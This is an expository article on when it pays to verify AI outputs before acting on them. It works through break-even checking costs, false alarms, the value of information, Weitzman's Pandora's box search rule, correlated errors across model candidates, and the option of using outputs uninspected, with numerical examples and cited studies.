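# When is it worth paying to verify an AI output before acting on it?

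## The decision to check an output before using it

Anyone who gives work to an AI system has to decide whether to check the result before acting on it. The result might be a summary of a contract, a change to a program, a reading of a scan or a mathematical proof. Checking takes time or money and often finds nothing wrong, but an error that gets through can do a lot of damage. Factories faced the same trade-off with incoming parts, and doctors faced it with diagnostic tests. Both had rules for it long before language models existed, and those rules apply to AI almost unchanged.

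The *overseer* is the person or AI system that decides whether to check an output and whether to act on it. The *error rate*, *q*, is the probability that an unchecked output is wrong. The *checking cost*, *c*, is the time or money one check takes, whoever or whatever does it. The *detection rate*, *s*, is the probability that a check finds an error when there is one. Repairing a detected error costs *R*. An *escaped error* is one still present when the output is used, and acting on an output that contains one costs *L*.

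### The break-even rule

An overseer who uses the output unchecked loses *L* with probability *q*, so the expected cost is *qL*. An overseer who checks pays *c* whatever happens. With probability *qs* there is an error and the check finds it, which adds *R*. With probability *q*(1 − *s*) there is an error and the check misses it, which adds *L*. The expected cost of checking is therefore *c* + *qsR* + *q*(1 − *s*)*L*. Subtract that from *qL* and the missed errors cancel, since they cost the same either way. The check pays when

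*q* × *s* × (*L* − *R*) > *c*.

Suppose an AI writes a report on a supplier's accounts. Acting on a wrong figure in it costs $2,000, and correcting the figure beforehand costs $100. A reviewer charges $40 to check the report and catches 80% of errors. Each caught error saves $1,900, so the break-even error rate is 40 / (0.8 × 1,900), or 2.6%. If 5% of such reports are wrong, the average cost per report is $100 unchecked and $64 checked. If 2% are wrong, the averages are $40 and $49.60, so the overseer saves money by using the report unchecked.

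*Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives* (2017), a post on Michel Baudin's blog, recounts a simpler version of the rule above that the statistician W. E. Deming gave factories in 1986. Deming divided the cost of inspecting one piece by the cost of accepting a defective one. A factory should inspect every piece if the defective fraction is above that ratio, and none if it is below. This version assumes a perfect inspector and free repairs, and it would put the break-even point for the supplier report at 2%. If every piece has the same error rate and the same stakes, inspection is worthwhile for all of them or for none, so checking one piece in ten is not a useful compromise. Spot checks can still help by revealing what the error rate is.

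The same calculation shows whether a better check is worth its price. Suppose an expert would charge $120 for the report and catch 95% of errors. The extra $80 raises detection by 15 percentage points, which is worth $14.25 when 5% of reports are wrong. The expert is worth the extra money only when more than 28% of reports are wrong. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) derives this rule, which compares added cost with added benefit, for chains of AI agents in which each agent works on the previous one's output. Checking the incoming material costs the same whether or not it contains errors, and removes only inherited errors. If the agents mostly introduce new errors themselves, even a perfect check of incoming material has little benefit.

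### False alarms and missed errors

Reviewers also object to things that are right. A *false alarm* is a check that reports an error in a correct output. Suppose the reviewer does this with 10% of correct reports, and that the overseer, unable to tell, spends the $100 on a needless repair each time. Checking now costs an extra (1 − *q*) × 0.1 × $100, and the break-even error rate rises from 2.6% to 3.3%. The expected costs per report are:

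| Error rate | No check | Check, no false alarms | Check, 10% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $40.00 | $49.60 | $59.40 |
| 3% | $60.00 | $54.40 | $64.10 |
| 5% | $100.00 | $64.00 | $73.50 |
| 10% | $200.00 | $88.00 | $97.00 |

At 3%, the false alarms turn a check that pays into one that does not.

Real inspectors can be worse than this. In *Visual Inspection Reliability for Precision Manufactured Parts*, 82 inspectors examined 140 parts of the kind that go into nuclear weapons. They rejected 85% of the defective parts, a little above the industry average of 80%, but they also rejected 35% of the good ones. At those rates, the break-even point for the supplier report would be 4.5%. Such a high false-alarm rate is unusual. According to *The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century*, inspectors generally miss defects much more often than they report ones that aren't there.

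Software can do far better where a question has a computable answer. The system in *FormaFin* (2026) turns clauses of financial covenants into formulas, computes the answers, and flags any language-model answer that disagrees. It caught 98.0 to 99.7% of open models' errors. Its false-alarm rate was about 5%, but fell to at most 0.8% on clauses where two versions of the formula-writing model provably agreed. With a check this cheap, false alarms can become the main expense. If one run cost $1 in the supplier example, needless repairs at a 5% false-alarm rate would cost nearly $5 a report. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.8% would lower the break-even error rate from 0.3% to 0.1%.

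A checker's detection rate can also fall if the checker sees the AI's answer first. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. The product was simulated, so these are not rates to expect in a clinic. But if a $40 check catches 20% of errors instead of 80% because the reviewer has already seen the AI's answer, the break-even error rate rises from 2.6% to 10.5%.

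### When a check cannot change the action

So far the overseer could either use the report or check it first. Usually there is also a *fallback*, which is what the overseer gets without a new output, such as the job done by hand. This example assumes that the $100 repair consists of doing the report by hand and that the handmade report is always right. It ignores false alarms.

At an error rate of 50%, the overseer is as unsure as possible whether the report is right, but a check is worth nothing because the overseer would do the job by hand for $100 whatever the review found. The reviewer misses a fifth of errors, so even after a clean review the report would have a one-in-six chance of being wrong and an expected loss of $333.

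The check is worth most at an error rate of 5%, where using the report without checking it and producing it by hand both cost $100. By 12.5%, the check is no longer worth its $40 cost, and above 21% it would not be worth using even if it were free.

Ronald Howard gave this idea its standard form in 1966. The *value of information* is the expected result of deciding with the information minus the expected result of deciding without it. Howard imagined a construction company bidding for a contract and asked how much it should pay a spy to learn the lowest rival bid. The information is worth the expected profit the company gains by changing its bid in response. If the company would make the same bid whatever the spy reported, the information is worth nothing.

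*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) considers an AI agent that can act on a stored memory, abstain, or pay to verify the memory first. It proves that verifying can help only if the result could change what the agent does. The agent's belief after verifying, averaged over the possible results, equals its belief before, so if the agent would do the same thing after either result, verifying adds a fee without reducing its expected loss. This means that raising the stakes can make a check worthless. Suppose the memory has a 10% chance of being false, the verifier is right 80% of the time, and abstaining costs $100. Verifying can help only if acting on a false memory costs between $325 and $3,700. Below that range, the agent acts whatever the verifier reports. Above it, the agent abstains even if the verifier reports that the memory is true, because the verifier is too unreliable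 to justify acting.

Doctors know the pattern as the threshold approach, which Pauker and Kassirer introduced in 1975. A doctor should test only when the probability of disease lies between two thresholds. Below the lower one, no test result would justify treatment, and above the upper one, no result would justify withholding it. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, a 2023 review by de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, gives such thresholds for hospital patients with HIV and possible tuberculosis. Testing makes sense between 8.2% and 97% for a stable patient, and between 0.08% and 23% for an unstable one. If the probability of tuberculosis is 50%, the doctor should test the stable patient but treat the unstable one at once.

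The review also gives a reason to calculate the break-even point rather than guess it. When asked how likely tuberculosis would have to be before they treated without a further test, clinicians mostly answered 20 to 50%, but calculations from the expected harms gave 2 to 3%. De Rooij and colleagues suggest that doctors may weigh a death caused by treatment more heavily than one from untreated disease. The formula leaves out that preference, so the gap may not be simply bad arithmetic. Overseers of AI may have similar reasons, but a guess at the break-even point could easily be off by a factor of ten.

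AI systems misjudge the value of checks too. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) gave seven language models scenarios in which they could pay to test one of two partners before deciding whether to replace a specific one. In 32 scenarios the best choice was not to test, but six of the models still bought a total of 108 tests. Of these, 107 were of the partner who was not up for replacement. In 61 cases the test would have had no value even if it were free.

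*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models a worker who can do a task alone, delegate it and check the result, or delegate it and trust the result. Small changes in the worker's ability or the AI's can abruptly change which option is best. In the supplier example, a rise in the error rate from 2% to 3% is enough to make a $40 review worth paying for.

### Putting numbers on the costs

Checking an output takes time as well as money. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, sells an automated review of code changes. According to its documentation, *Code Review*, the average review costs $15 to $25 and takes 20 minutes. The price covers the computing, but the developer also has to wait or switch to another task, then read the findings. *The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026) tested language models on six kinds of document work from regulated finance. Having a model re-read and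 correct its own output took 2.3 times as long as a plain run, with no detectable gain in accuracy. Some checks cost little. *One note in three* (2026), a census of errors by AI scribes (software that listens to a medical consultation and writes the note), used about $530 of model calls to find and verify errors in 565 notes.

Error rates are hard to pin down because they depend on both the task and the definition of an error. In Ahuja's tests on synthetic fund documents, which were cleaner than real ones, the models extracted fixed fields without a mistake, but about a fifth of their answers were wrong when they had to reconcile a balance against a list of transactions. An overseer who applied one average rate to all document work would check the extractions unnecessarily. In *One note in three*, the share of notes flagged rose from 28% to 97% when only the review standard changed. In the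 rule, *q* should include only errors that would cause the loss *L*.

*L*, the cost of an escaped error, is often a guess, because a defective part does more damage the further it travels and much of the damage is to the company's reputation. It can help to calculate how large *L* would have to be to justify a review. With a 5% error rate, a $40 review is worth paying for if an escaped error costs more than $1,100, and most overseers can say whether theirs would. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) does the same calculation for time. A tool that saves 18 minutes a task but lets through three extra errors per hundred tasks is worth using only if an escaped error takes less than 600 minutes to deal with.

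The person who skips the check may not bear the loss from an error. Lijo imagines two analysts with the same AI-written brief. One spends 34 minutes on it and corrects two wrong figures. The other likes the draft and finishes in six minutes. Measured by time alone, the second analyst is far more productive, but both errors remain for whoever relies on the brief. An overseer who bears $600 of a $2,000 loss has no selfish reason to buy a $40 review until the error rate reaches 10%, although the review is worthwhile for everyone taken together from 2.6%.

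### One output, many candidates, many jobs

The discussion so far concerns a single output that the overseer will either use or not. Two other forms of the problem have become common because AI can produce outputs quickly, while checking them carefully still takes time.

An overseer can now ask for ten drafts and keep one, which few people did when each extra draft took someone another day of work. Each draft is a *candidate*, one of several outputs produced for the same job, of which the overseer will use at most one. Errors in the discarded candidates do no harm. The fallback may now be the best candidate already checked, so a new one has to beat it. The overseer has to choose which candidate to inspect first and when to stop. In the economic theory of search, both choices depend on a break-even figure for each candidate, called its reservation value. The simplest case is an agent that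 tries again until a verifier accepts the result, as in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026). If half of all attempts at a step are wrong and the verifier never errs, the agent needs two attempts and two checks on average.

Easier generation also increases the number of separate jobs to check. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reported that code output per engineer had grown 200% in a year, that review had become a bottleneck, and that reviewers skimmed many changes that needed a close reading. Each change has its own place in the program, so a good one cannot replace a bad one, and an error in any of them goes into use unless someone catches it. If the reviewers have time for every check that passes the break-even rule, the overseer can apply the rule to each change in turn. If they don't, time spent on one change is unavailable for others, and the cost of a check includes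 whatever the reviewers would have caught elsewhere in that time. The overseer then has to decide how long each check should last as well as whether to make it.

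## Weitzman's problem: which candidate to inspect first, and when to stop

A complete plan for inspecting several candidates must cover every possible sequence of findings, and the number of sequences soon becomes unmanageable. Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, proved that under certain conditions the best plan needs only one number for each candidate, called its reservation value, which the overseer can calculate without considering the other candidates.

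### Boxes, prizes and reservation values

Weitzman called the searcher Pandora. She faces several closed boxes, each containing a prize of unknown worth *X*. She knows how likely each possible prize is, and she must pay *c* to open a box. The prizes are independent, so she learns nothing about one box by opening another. She can open boxes in any order and stop when she likes. She pays for every box she opens but keeps only the best prize she has found, or her fallback if that is better. For an overseer of AI, each box is a candidate, opening it means inspecting the candidate, and the prize is what the candidate is worth in use.

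Suppose Pandora already holds something worth *y* and only one box remains. Opening it helps only if the prize is worth more than *y*, so the average improvement is E[max(*X* − *y*, 0)]. The more she already holds, the smaller this is. The reservation value *z* is the holding at which the improvement exactly covers the cost:

E[max(*X* − *z*, 0)] = *c*.

If she holds less than *z*, she should open the box, and if she holds more, she should leave it closed.

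Weitzman's rule extends this to any number of boxes. Pandora opens them in descending order of *z* and stops when the best prize so far, or her fallback, exceeds the *z* of every box still closed. Each box's *z* is calculated as if that box were the only one left, so adding or removing a box never changes the *z* of the others.

### The less promising project first

In Weitzman's example, a research department chooses between two ways of making the same product. Project alpha costs 15 to develop and will save either 100 or 55, with equal probability. Project omega costs 20 and will save 240 with a probability of 20%, and otherwise nothing. Alpha takes one period to develop and omega takes two, and the interest rate is 10% per period. The department will use only one even if it develops both.

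The department should develop omega first, even though alpha is cheaper, faster and less risky. Developing only alpha has an expected gain of 55.5, compared with 19.7 for only omega. But starting with omega and turning to alpha if omega fails is worth 56.3, slightly more than the 55.9 from the best plan that starts with alpha.

The reason is easier to see without the delays and the interest. Omega's reservation value is then 140 and alpha's is 70. Starting with omega is worth 78, and starting with alpha is worth 75. Both plans end with the same technology in use. If the department starts with alpha, it will want to try omega whatever alpha turns out to save, so it always pays for both. If it starts with omega, it has a one-in-five chance of finding a saving of 240 and not having to spend the 15 on alpha, which reduces the average development cost by 3.

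A box is worth opening early because it might end the search, and only a high prize can do that. This is why *z* depends only on prizes above it. If Alpha's poorer outcome were 0 instead of 55, the project would be worth much less, but its reservation value would still be 70 and its place in the order would stay the same. Spreading out the high prizes while keeping the average constant raises *z*, and Weitzman concluded that options with a small chance of a high prize are good to try early.

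This reasoning assumes that the searcher can try another option after a failure. A department with the budget for only one project should choose alpha. Weitzman warned that the rule does not give the right order when Pandora can open only some of the boxes, and an overseer who has time for only one inspection before a deadline faces the same limit.

### Three AI candidates

Many AI outputs are either right or useless. Suppose a right one is worth 100 and a wrong one nothing, and let *p* be the probability that a candidate is right, which is 1 minus its error rate. An overseer who already holds *z* gains 100 − *z* with probability *p*, so the reservation value solves *p*(100 − *z*) = *c*, and

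*z* = 100 − *c*/*p*.

The last term is the average amount the overseer would spend on inspections to find one right answer among many candidates of this kind. The overseer therefore first inspects the candidate with the highest chance of success per dollar of checking. Weitzman noted that the same principle gives the best way to search for a lost object.

Take three candidates:

| Candidate | Chance of being right | Checking cost | Reservation value |
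|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 20 | 60 |
| B | 20% | 5 | 75 |
| C | 90% | 50 | 44 |

The overseer has a fallback worth 50, perhaps an older solution that does half the job. B is probably wrong, but the overseer can find out for only 5, so the overseer inspects B first. If B is right, the search ends. If B is wrong, the overseer inspects A, because A's reservation value of 60 is above the fallback. If A is wrong as well, the overseer takes the fallback and does not inspect C, whose reservation value of 44 is below 50.

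Checking B first, then A if B is wrong, is worth 59 on average, while the reverse order is worth 57.5. In either order, the overseer has a 60% chance of finding a right answer and otherwise takes the fallback, so the average payoff before checking costs is 80. Checking B first costs 5 plus an 80% chance of spending another 20, or 21 on average. Checking A first costs 20 plus a 50% chance of spending another 5, or 22.5 on average.

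The order of A and B makes little difference here. Inspecting C is a much bigger mistake, but an easy one to make because C is the candidate most likely to be right. An overseer who starts with C, then tries B and A if C fails, can expect 45.9, which is less than the fallback was worth before any checking. Sending A and B to two reviewers at once also lowers the expected value, to 55, because the overseer pays for both reviews even when one would have been enough.

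The value of the fallback determines how far down the list the overseer goes, but doesn't affect the order. If the fallback were below 44, C would be worth inspecting after the other two had failed. If it were between 60 and 75, only B would be worth inspecting, and if it were above 75, the overseer should inspect nothing.

### Why the rule is optimal

Weitzman's proof shows that if a plan first opens a box with a lower reservation value, Pandora can improve it by moving the box with the highest reservation value to the front. Kleinberg, Waggoner and Weyl (2016) found a shorter argument, based on financial options, in their auction paper *Descending Price Optimally Coordinates Search*. Kesselheim's (2020) lecture notes, *Pandora's Box*, retell that argument with an investor who offers Pandora a deal.

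The investor pays for each candidate's inspection and in return takes any value above that candidate's *z*. For candidate B, the investor pays 5 for a 20% chance of collecting 100 − 75 = 25, which is worth 5 on average. Because of how *z* is defined, the investor breaks even on every candidate. The overseer now inspects for free but gets at most a candidate's *capped value*, min(*X*, *z*). For a right answer, this is 75 from B, 60 from A and 44 from C.

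With free inspections, no plan can do better than always getting the highest capped value available, counting the fallback as 50. B is right 20% of the time, which gives 75. A is right and B wrong 40% of the time, which gives 60. In the remaining 40% the overseer gets 50. The average is 59.

Without the investor, the overseer pays for the inspections and keeps any value above *z*. On average, that extra value equals the inspection costs, but only if the overseer uses every inspected candidate that turns out to be worth more than its *z*. If the overseer leaves such a candidate unused, they have paid for the inspection without getting the extra value. So no plan can beat 59 without the investor either.

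Weitzman's rule reaches that limit. If an inspected candidate is worth more than its own *z*, it is also worth more than every *z* further down the list, so the overseer stops and uses it, and no bonus is lost. During the search, the value of the best find can only rise and the highest remaining *z* can only fall. Once the best find is worth more than every remaining *z*, no uninspected candidate can have a higher capped value. An overseer who starts with A falls short of the limit in the 10% of cases where both A and B are right. That overseer stops at A, whose capped value is 60, and misses B, whose capped value is 75. Losing 15 in 10% of cases accounts for the difference between 59 and 57.5.

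### Where AI outputs break the assumptions

Weitzman's theorem assumes that Pandora knows the odds for each box, that opening a box reveals exactly what it is worth, and that she can't keep a prize without opening its box. Often none of these assumptions holds for someone overseeing AI. The overseer seldom knows in advance how likely a new model is to get a new kind of task right, though an algorithm in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (2025) learns when to stop from the samples themselves. Reviewers miss errors, and some checks are partial by design. *The Pandora's Box Problem with Sequential Inspections* (Aouad, Ji and Shaposhnik, 2025) adds cheaper partial openings of this kind to the model. Anyone can also use an AI output without inspecting it, and *Whether or not to open Pandora's box* (Doval, 2017) shows that this option can change both the order of inspection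 and the stopping rule.

The other assumption is that the candidates' values are independent. It is almost bound to fail when the candidates come from one model, because they share its training, its gaps in knowledge and its interpretation of the request. Weitzman expected that dependent prizes could make the best plan very complicated, since opening one box would also give information about the closed ones.

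### How far AI candidates share their faults

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured this on Fermi questions, which ask for a rough estimate of a quantity. Across four data sets, the errors of two answers had a correlation of 0.73 to 0.91 when the answers came from the same small model, and 0.37 to 0.60 when they came from different models. After subtracting a model's average error on each question, the correlation between its answers almost disappeared. The answers do vary independently, but around an error they all share on that question. Averaging 30 unbiased, independent answers would have cut the error by 57 to 85%. The typical team of 30 achieved about 2% of that improvement.

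Programs show the same pattern, but less severely. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues had 12 models solve 224 programming problems and compared which tests each solution failed. The solutions failed the same tests far more often than chance would predict. Taking a majority vote among five programs raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all the programs came from the same model, that share fell below 30%.

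Both studies combined answers without inspecting any of them, and an overseer who inspects answers can do better. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of multiple-choice questions correctly, while the best single model got 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. But for 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. If an overseer checks the most popular answer and finds it wrong, they can discard every candidate that gives it without checking the others. When answers are short enough to compare quickly, it makes sense to treat each distinct answer as one box, however many models gave it.

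Longer outputs are harder to group in this way, because two programs or two reports can look different but contain the same fault. The overseer then has to judge the remaining candidates by how the inspected ones turned out. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) describes this with a simple model in which each problem has its own probability that an attempt will succeed. The overseer doesn't know that probability, and each failed attempt suggests that it is low.

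### What a failed inspection does to the next reservation value

Suppose half of all jobs are easy and half are hard, and the overseer can't tell which kind a job is. A model gets 80% of its attempts right on easy jobs and 20% on hard ones, so each candidate has a 50% chance of being right. If checking a candidate costs 20, its reservation value is 60, the same as candidate A's. The fallback is again worth 50.

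The overseer inspects one candidate and finds it wrong. The probability that the job is hard rises from 50% to 80%, and the chance that the next candidate is right falls from 50% to 32%. The next candidate's reservation value drops from 60 to 37.5, so the overseer should stop and take the fallback. If the candidates had been independent, a second inspection would have been worthwhile.

With two candidates, stopping after one failure is worth 55. An overseer who wrongly treats them as independent, and so inspects the second if the first fails, gets 53. Two independent candidates would be worth 57.5, so the shared faults remove all the benefit of having a second one.

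The optimality proof fails here because it requires a candidate's quality to be unrelated to whether the overseer chose to inspect it. The overseer inspects the second candidate only after the first has failed, when the second is more likely than usual to be wrong. Under the deal, the investor would pay 20 for that inspection and collect only 12.80 on average.

Shared faults can also change the order of inspection. Suppose the overseer has a third candidate, from a model with unrelated errors, which costs 20 to inspect and is right 45% of the time. Its reservation value is 55.6, so at first it ranks below both candidates from the first model. If one of those fails inspection, the third candidate moves ahead of the other and is worth inspecting. In practice, different models share some errors, so the failure would lower the third candidate's reservation value too, but probably by less.

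Gergatsouli and Tzamos (2023), in *Weitzman's Rule for Pandora's Box with Correlations*, turned this updating into a general procedure in which the searcher applies Weitzman's rule but recalculates every reservation value after each inspection. They studied the version of the problem in which the searcher minimises the sum of the checking costs and the cost of the option chosen. The procedure's average total cost is at most 4.428 times that of the best plan that fixes the order of inspection in advance. Bansal, Huang and Zhu (2025), in *Optimal 4-Approximation for the Correlated Pandora's Problem*, reduced the factor to 4 with a different method. No efficient algorithm can achieve a lower factor unless P = NP.

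A factor of four is a weak guarantee for an overseer. If a right answer is worth 100 and the best plan would cost 20 in total, the guarantee allows a cost of 80, which would cut the net gain from 80 to 20. If the best plan costs 30, the guarantee allows a cost of 120, which would be a net loss. *Pandora's Box with Correlations* (Chawla, Gergatsouli and colleagues, 2019) showed that for a searcher who maximises value minus cost, no efficient algorithm can promise any fixed fraction of the best result. Both results describe the worst case over every possible pattern of correlation, and recalculating may do much better on the patterns that AI candidates have. Chawla's survey talk *Optimization with Costly Information* (2026) lists as an open question which assumptions would make the maximising problem easier.

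### Inspecting a candidate for what it reveals

When candidates are correlated, inspecting one can be useful even if the overseer is unlikely to use it. In an extreme example from Chawla's talk, the first box is never worth keeping, but the number inside identifies the one good box among the others. Pandora should open the first box and then go straight to the good one. With AI outputs, the overseer might learn from a failed candidate that the model misread an instruction, and could then skip every candidate with the same misreading.

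Weitzman suspected that, other things being equal, it would be better to start with a box whose prize is highly correlated with the rest. Bizzarri and Lomys (2024), in *Pandora's Box Problem with Correlations*, worked out when the information from correlation can change the order of two boxes that cost the same to inspect. If each prize is either good or bad, the box more likely to hold a good one should come first, however strong the correlation. With three levels of quality, the correlation can reverse that order.

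The following example meets their conditions for a reversal. Two drafts, M and N, can each be excellent (worth 100), usable (70) or useless (0). Inspecting each draft costs 15, and the overseer has no fallback. The table gives the probability of each combination.

| | N excellent | N usable | N useless |
|---|---|---|---|
| **M excellent** | 20% | 0% | 10% |
| **M usable** | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| **M useless** | 0% | 10% | 30% |

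Both drafts are excellent 30% of the time, but M is usable more often and useless less often. M's reservation value is 60 and N's is 58, so Weitzman's rule would put M first. Whichever draft comes first, the overseer should inspect the other only if the first is useless. But starting with N is worth 38.5, compared with 37 for starting with M. When N is useless, M has a one-in-five chance of being excellent, but when M is useless, N is never excellent. Starting with N leads to a second inspection more often, but the overseer ends up with an excellent draft 40% of the time instead of 30%.

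The gain is small, and an overseer would rarely know a table like this well enough to find it. An overseer is more likely to know what the candidates have in common, such as an algorithm used in ten programs or a lemma that ten proofs depend on. *Nested search* (2026) studies options that form a tree, in which the searcher uncovers shared features before individual ones. A rule based on one index for each branch is again optimal.

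Suppose a model's drafts all follow one plan, which has a 50% chance of being sound. If the plan is sound, each draft has an 80% chance of being right; otherwise, none is. A right draft is worth 100, and a full inspection costs 20 and reveals only whether the draft is right. Each draft has a 40% chance of being right and a reservation value of 50, so inspecting it gains nothing over a fallback worth 50. The overseer can instead check the plan alone for 5. Half the time the plan is unsound, and the overseer takes the fallback. Otherwise, each draft's reservation value rises to 75. Checking the plan first has an expected value of 55 with one draft and 57 with two, compared with 50 for taking the fallback immediately.

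An overseer may also have no idea how closely the candidates' faults are linked. Auster and Che (2025), in *Pandora's Box Reopened*, consider a searcher who allows for every possible pattern and tries to limit the worst possible regret, meaning the shortfall from what someone who knew the contents would have earned. The worst case is a single good box among useless ones. Adding boxes that cost at least as much to open makes this searcher less willing to start, and with enough boxes of nearly equal cost the searcher almost never starts. Someone who maximises expected value can ignore the extra boxes. Making some candidates stand out, for instance by recommending where to begin, helps the cautious searcher.

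### Getting candidates with different faults

Because shared faults reduce the value of every candidate after the first, an overseer can benefit from getting candidates from different sources. It is less clear how different the sources need to be. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer, or with the same base architecture, shared more errors than other models did, but the study of Fermi questions found no clear difference between models of the same family and other pairs. The 2025 study also found that more accurate models shared more errors, so two of the strongest available models may be less different than they seem.

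Nogueira and colleagues found that the choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the style of prompt, but changing the language can still help a little. In *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026), models translated descriptions of programming tasks into pairs of formal specifications. On one set of tasks, when both specifications were wrong, they were wrong in the same way 25.2% of the time if the models wrote both in one language, and 21.9% if they used two specially designed languages. On a second set, the figure fell from 10.1% to 5.7%.

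## Using an output without inspecting it

An overseer who may use an output unchecked can sometimes do much better than Weitzman's rule allows. For candidates A, B and C, following that rule was worth 59 and never led to checking C, which is right 90% of the time but costs 50 to check. If a wrong answer is useless but harmless, using C unchecked is worth 90 on average.

Doval studied this version of the problem, in which Pandora may either open a closed box or take it unopened. Each box now needs a second number besides its reservation value.

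### Three choices for one candidate

Suppose one candidate is left, worth an uncertain amount *X*, and the overseer also has a fallback. Using the candidate unchecked brings in its average value. A check costs *c*, but it lets the overseer switch to the fallback if the candidate turns out to be worse. With a fallback worth *b*, being able to switch is worth E[max(*b* − *X*, 0)] on average. The *backup value* is the *b* at which this exactly covers the cost of the check:

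E[max(*b* − *X*, 0)] = *c*.

If the fallback is worth less than *b*, the overseer should use the candidate without checking it. If the fallback is worth between *b* and the reservation value, checking the candidate is worthwhile. If the fallback is worth more than the reservation value, the overseer should keep it and ignore the candidate.

For example, a candidate might be right with probability 90%, be worth 100 if right and nothing if wrong, and cost 5 to check. The overseer switches only in the 10% of cases where the candidate is wrong, so the backup value *b* satisfies 0.1 × *b* = 5, which gives *b* = 50. The reservation value is 100 − 5/0.9, or 94.4.

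| Fallback | Use unchecked | Check first | Keep the fallback | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90 | 87 | 20 | Use unchecked |
| 70 | 90 | 92 | 70 | Check |
| 97 | 90 | 94.7 | 97 | Keep the fallback |

Finding an error helps the overseer little when the fallback is worth 20, because the fallback is not much better than the wrong output. If the fallback is worth 97, even a right answer would add only 3.

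The check is most useful when the fallback is worth 90, the same as the unchecked candidate. It then improves the average result by 9, not counting its cost. A check that costs more than 9, such as C's, which costs 50, is therefore never worth buying, whatever the fallback is worth.

### When a wrong output does damage

Now suppose that using a wrong output loses 200. The equation becomes 0.1 × (*b* + 200) = 5, and the backup value falls from 50 to −150. The candidate is now worth 70 on average if used unchecked. It is worth 85 if checked first, even with a fallback of 0, because the overseer discards a wrong output before it does harm. Using it unchecked would be better only if the fallback were a loss of more than 150, which could happen if a service is down and every hour of delay causes large losses.

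The reservation value depends only on the good outcomes, so it is still 94.4. The backup value, which depends only on the bad outcomes, is *c*/*q* − *L* in the notation of the break-even rule. With a fallback of 0, checking is therefore better than unchecked use when *qL* > *c*, which is the break-even rule for a perfect check and free repairs.

Neither a low error rate nor a high average value is therefore enough to justify skipping a check. The candidate above has an average value of 70 and needs a check whenever the fallback is worth between −150 and 94.4, whereas a candidate certain to be worth 70 never needs one.

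The same applies to C. If the loss from a wrong answer were more than 400, using C unchecked would be worth less than the fallback of 50, and the overseer would go back to checking B and then A.

### Why one ranking is no longer enough

With several candidates, the overseer has to decide which to inspect and which to save for possible use unchecked. Multiplied by ten, the figures in one of Doval's examples could describe two drafts that each cost 10 to inspect:

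| | Excellent (100) | Passable (20) | Useless (0) | Average | Reservation value | Backup value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft 1 | 70% | 20% | 10% | 74 | 85.7 | 46.7 |
| Draft 2 | 50% | 20% | 30% | 54 | 80 | 28 |

Draft 1 is better on every measure, and an overseer following Weitzman's rule would inspect it first. Inspecting draft 1 first, and using draft 2 unchecked unless draft 1 is excellent, is worth 76.2. If the overseer instead inspects draft 2 first, and uses draft 1 unchecked unless draft 2 is excellent, the value rises to 77. Using draft 1 without inspecting either draft is worth 74.

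Draft 1 is both the best draft to inspect and the best to use without inspection. Once the overseer has paid to inspect it, they can no longer save that money by using it uninspected. Although inspecting draft 1 gives a better chance of ending the search early, the saving matters slightly more here.

*The Gittins Index* (2025), a tutorial on a general form of the reservation value, explains which step of the optimality proof fails when inspection is optional. In Weitzman's problem, if opening a box is the right choice against some alternative, it is also the right choice against any worse alternative. With optional inspection, the right choice changes from opening the box to taking it unopened as the alternative gets worse. The right choice for one candidate can therefore depend on how the others turned out, and a ranking fixed in advance can't reflect that.

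Doval found conditions under which Weitzman's order survives. One is that all the candidates cost the same to inspect and have the same average value, but some are riskier than others. Suppose a cautious draft is worth 50 or 70, a bold one is worth 0 or 120, each outcome is equally likely, and a check costs 5. Either draft is worth 60 on average if used unchecked. The overseer should inspect the bold draft and, if it turns out to be worth 0, use the cautious one unchecked. This plan is worth 85 on average after subtracting the cost of the check. Weitzman's order survives because the riskier draft is the better one to inspect, which leaves the safer one to use unchecked.

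Weitzman's order also still applies when all candidates have the same two possible values and cost the same to check, as with a batch of answers that are each right or wrong. If the overseer checks any answer, they should start with the one most likely to be right. But it may now be best to stop early and use an unchecked answer.

Outside such cases the problem is hard. Fu, Li and Liu (2022), in *Pandora Box Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection*, proved that finding the best plan is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm can do it in every case unless P = NP. Their proof starts from the known hard problem of deciding whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums. They built a set of boxes from the list so that the best order of inspection reveals the most even split. Each box needs only three possible values (nothing, half and full), so allowing half-good outputs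 is enough to make the general problem hard. If every box is worth either nothing or the full amount, and there is no other fallback, an efficient algorithm exists.

The best plan still has a simple form, even when it is hard to find. Beyhaghi and Cai (2022), in *Pandora's Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection: Optimal Structure and a PTAS*, showed that the overseer needs to consider only one candidate for use unchecked, and Fu and colleagues independently reached the same result. The overseer first inspects some of the others in a fixed order, and finding that order is the hard part. If none of them is good enough, the overseer uses the chosen candidate unchecked. If one is, the overseer switches to Weitzman's rule for the remaining candidates, and may then inspect the chosen candidate after all.

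### Committing in advance

In a simpler approach, called a *committing policy*, the overseer labels each candidate either "never inspect" or "never use without inspecting" before inspecting any of them, and keeps to the labels. *Pandora's Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection* (Beyhaghi and Kleinberg, 2019) introduced the term and showed that the best such policy is easy to find.

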